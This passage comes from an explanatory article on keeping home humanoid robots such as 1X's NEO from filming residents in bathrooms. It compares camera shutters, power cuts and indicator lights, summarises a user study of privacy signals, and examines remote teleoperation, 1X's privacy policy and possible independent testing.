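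The trial on a full-size robot, the humanoid ARI, was much smaller. ARI followed one rule for when a patient stops exercising. It showed the next exercise or asked how the patient wanted to continue. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, and the trial did not include a privacy rule.

If the enforcer runs on another computer, designers also have to decide what the robot does when the Wi-Fi fails. For a bathroom, the robot should treat a missing answer as a refusal and wait in the hall.

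### Ways to make "off" true

A monitor can hold the robot at the door until *cam* is false, but something still has to turn the camera off. The simplest method is to set a software flag that makes the driver stop capturing, but the robot can also cut the camera's power or close a shutter over the lens. Power switches and shutters protect much better if a person operates them by hand.

| Method | Bug in the camera driver | Intruder controlling the software | Manufacturer | What the resident can see |
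|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flag | no protection | no protection | no protection | nothing reliable |
| Power cut by software | protects | no protection | no protection | a light, if wired to the camera's supply |
| Power cut by hand | protects | protects | only if the wiring is as described | the switch, but not the wiring |
| Shutter moved by software | protects | no protection, but opening it is visible | no protection, but opening it is visible | whether the lens is covered |
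| Cover fitted by hand | protects | protects, unless the robot removes it | protects, unless the robot removes it | whether the lens is covered |

An indicator light is useful only if it is wired to the camera. If software controls the light separately, an intruder can film with the light off. If the light shares the camera's power supply, it comes on whenever the camera has power, but the resident can't see whether it is wired this way. If the light breaks, the camera will also seem to be off even when it is filming.

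An opaque cover is the only one of these methods that a resident can check without trusting anybody, but it has to cover every lens. NEO has two, and its microphones would still work with both covered. NEO also has hands, so the resident may have to attach the cover so that the robot can't remove it.

A cover fitted by hand is impractical for the towel errand because the resident may be in the shower when the robot reaches the door, so a motorised shutter works better. A small switch can detect when the shutter is fully closed, and the oracle can set *cam* from that signal instead of from the last command. The robot then waits in the hall until the lens is covered, so it needs no switching margin.

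The remaining weakness is that an intruder could open the shutter while the resident is behind the shower curtain. To prevent this, an engineer could have a small, separate controller cut the camera's power whenever it detects a radio tag at the bathroom door. If the controller has no network connection and the main computer can't override it, an intruder in the main software can't switch the camera back on. The resident would still have to trust the manufacturer to have built it that way.

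### What people believe a robot is doing

*Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) describes three focus groups in which a total of 22 people devised ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection is off. The researchers condensed the ideas into 86 patterns. Of these, 33 physically block the function, for example with a cover over the lens, and 53 only signal that it is off, for example with a light, a spoken message or crossed arms.

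Then 1,720 people each read a one-sentence description of one pattern and rated it on eight scales from 0 to 100, giving 20 ratings per pattern. A physical cover over the camera scored highest for privacy, followed by detaching the microphone and pulling out its cable. Eight of the ten best patterns overall physically prevented the function, and the other two were hand gestures.

Most differences between the patterns were small. A statistical grouping put 80 of the 86 in the same cluster, and people often disagreed with each other about the same pattern. The low-scoring patterns included a robot that covers its ears and one that parks against a pillow to block its microphone. A robot that "kills itself" to disable everything scored well on privacy and trust, but people found it by far the most disturbing.

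The ratings measure how protected people feel. Two of the ten highest-rated patterns are meant to prevent filming by locking the robot's wheels or stopping it from rotating, but a camera that can't move still films whatever is in front of it. A manufacturer that chose its indicator by survey score alone could pick one that reassures residents without protecting them.

Focus group participants preferred physical barriers because a barrier works even if the company is untrustworthy, whereas a light requires trust in the company. For very capable robots, they wanted barriers that the robot couldn't undo, such as a lock on the outside of its box. They also recognized that many of these measures are useless while the robot is working. Windl and colleagues tested only written descriptions and did not consider how hard the patterns would be to build, so their results justify trying a lens cover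 on a real robot but don't prove that it would work best.

### When a person is driving

Some of the first home humanoids depend on remote operators. 1X's product page says that NEO works autonomously by default and that owners can schedule a 1X "Expert" for chores the robot doesn't know. But according to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that operators would do most of the work at first. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, also reported in July that operators would initially control the robot.

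1X's launch announcement says that an Expert will "guide" NEO but doesn't say what the Expert can see. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Expert, a 1X employee, sees through NEO's eyes and hears through its ears. According to the product page, owners can also pilot NEO from anywhere with an app and a VR headset, so a relative with access to the account could look around the flat.

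1X has made several promises about these sessions, mostly through the press:

| Promise | As reported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | the owner sets the times and can block any session (Ynetnews, The Jerusalem Post) | whether a guest or another resident can refuse |
| No-go zones | the robot won't enter marked rooms under remote control (Ynetnews) | whether the operator can look in from the hall |
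| Blurring | faces (Ynetnews) or whole figures (The Jerusalem Post) | how often the software misses someone |
| Opting out | the owner can refuse some data collection and sharing (BGR) | what the operator still sees live |

If the software blurs only faces, an operator can still see the resident's naked body. Masking the whole figure would hide it, but this is unreliable. Axis, which makes security cameras, warns in its instructions that AI-based masking of people "may be imperfect in certain instances". For strict privacy it recommends masking everything that moves against a fixed background, but a walking robot has no fixed background.

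Even if a resident opts out of data collection, the operator still needs a live picture to do the chore. Børnich also told The Jerusalem Post that there is always a risk of security breaches. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, a Reddit user worries that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a home through the robot. The user doubts that this would be legal, but if only 1X's servers enforced the rule, the resident would have no technical protection against such a search.

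The robot should therefore enforce the limits itself and check an operator's commands as it would check a program's. A monitor that checks only navigation goals isn't enough, because an operator may steer with a stream of small movements that never name the bathroom as a destination. The monitor has to check each movement against the robot's position and block any that would take it across the bathroom threshold. To keep the operator from looking in, it must also apply the view rule and cut the video whenever the bathroom is in view. The operator can't steer without video, so the robot would then have to stop or turn away by itself.

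A resident should also be able to tell when someone is connected. The Robot Report argues that 1X must be open about when a person is in control. NEO's "Emotive Ear Rings" display its status, such as battery and attention, according to the product page. A ring that showed a remote session would be useful, but if software controls it, it has the same weakness as a software-controlled camera light.

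### Who can check the promises

The documents that buyers accept contain little about any of this. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to declare that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated on 27 October, the day before the launch, covers the website, payments, marketing and job applicants. It doesn't mention the robot or its cameras, operators, zones or blurring. It allows 1X to disclose personal information to the authorities when the company believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate, and to change the policy at any time. 1X may well give owners a fuller policy with the robot, but the policy that customers accepted when they paid the deposit contained no promise about the bathroom.

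Neither the policy nor the launch announcement mentions an outside audit or certificate. No independent test of NEO's zones or blurring seems to have been published, which is unsurprising because 1X is only starting deliveries.

Existing schemes cover only part of the problem. The European standard ETSI EN 303 645 sets basic security requirements for connected consumer devices and requires manufacturers to tell users which sensors a device has. It does not include a test of whether a camera stays off in a particular room. Under the GDPR, a company can voluntarily have its processing of personal data certified for up to three years. Such a certificate could cover how 1X handles operators' video, but the robot's shutter could still be faulty.

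Residents can check for themselves whether a shutter closes before the robot enters the bathroom and whether the owner's remote control can send the robot into a no-go zone. Monitoring the home's internet traffic is less informative, and switching off the Wi-Fi would not prove that nobody is watching, because NEO can also send data over 5G without using the household's router.

A testing laboratory could go further if the manufacturer cooperated. It could put a mannequin in the bathroom, ask an operator to use the robot for chores in the rest of the flat, and record the operator's screen. It could repeat the test with the door open, a mirror in the hall, poor light and a lost Wi-Fi connection, and have the operator try to steer the robot into the bathroom. It should also measure the camera's power draw, as in the test with 300 towel errands. 1X says that NEO gains abilities with every software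 update, so the laboratory would have to repeat at least part of the test after each update that affects the camera, the zones or remote control.
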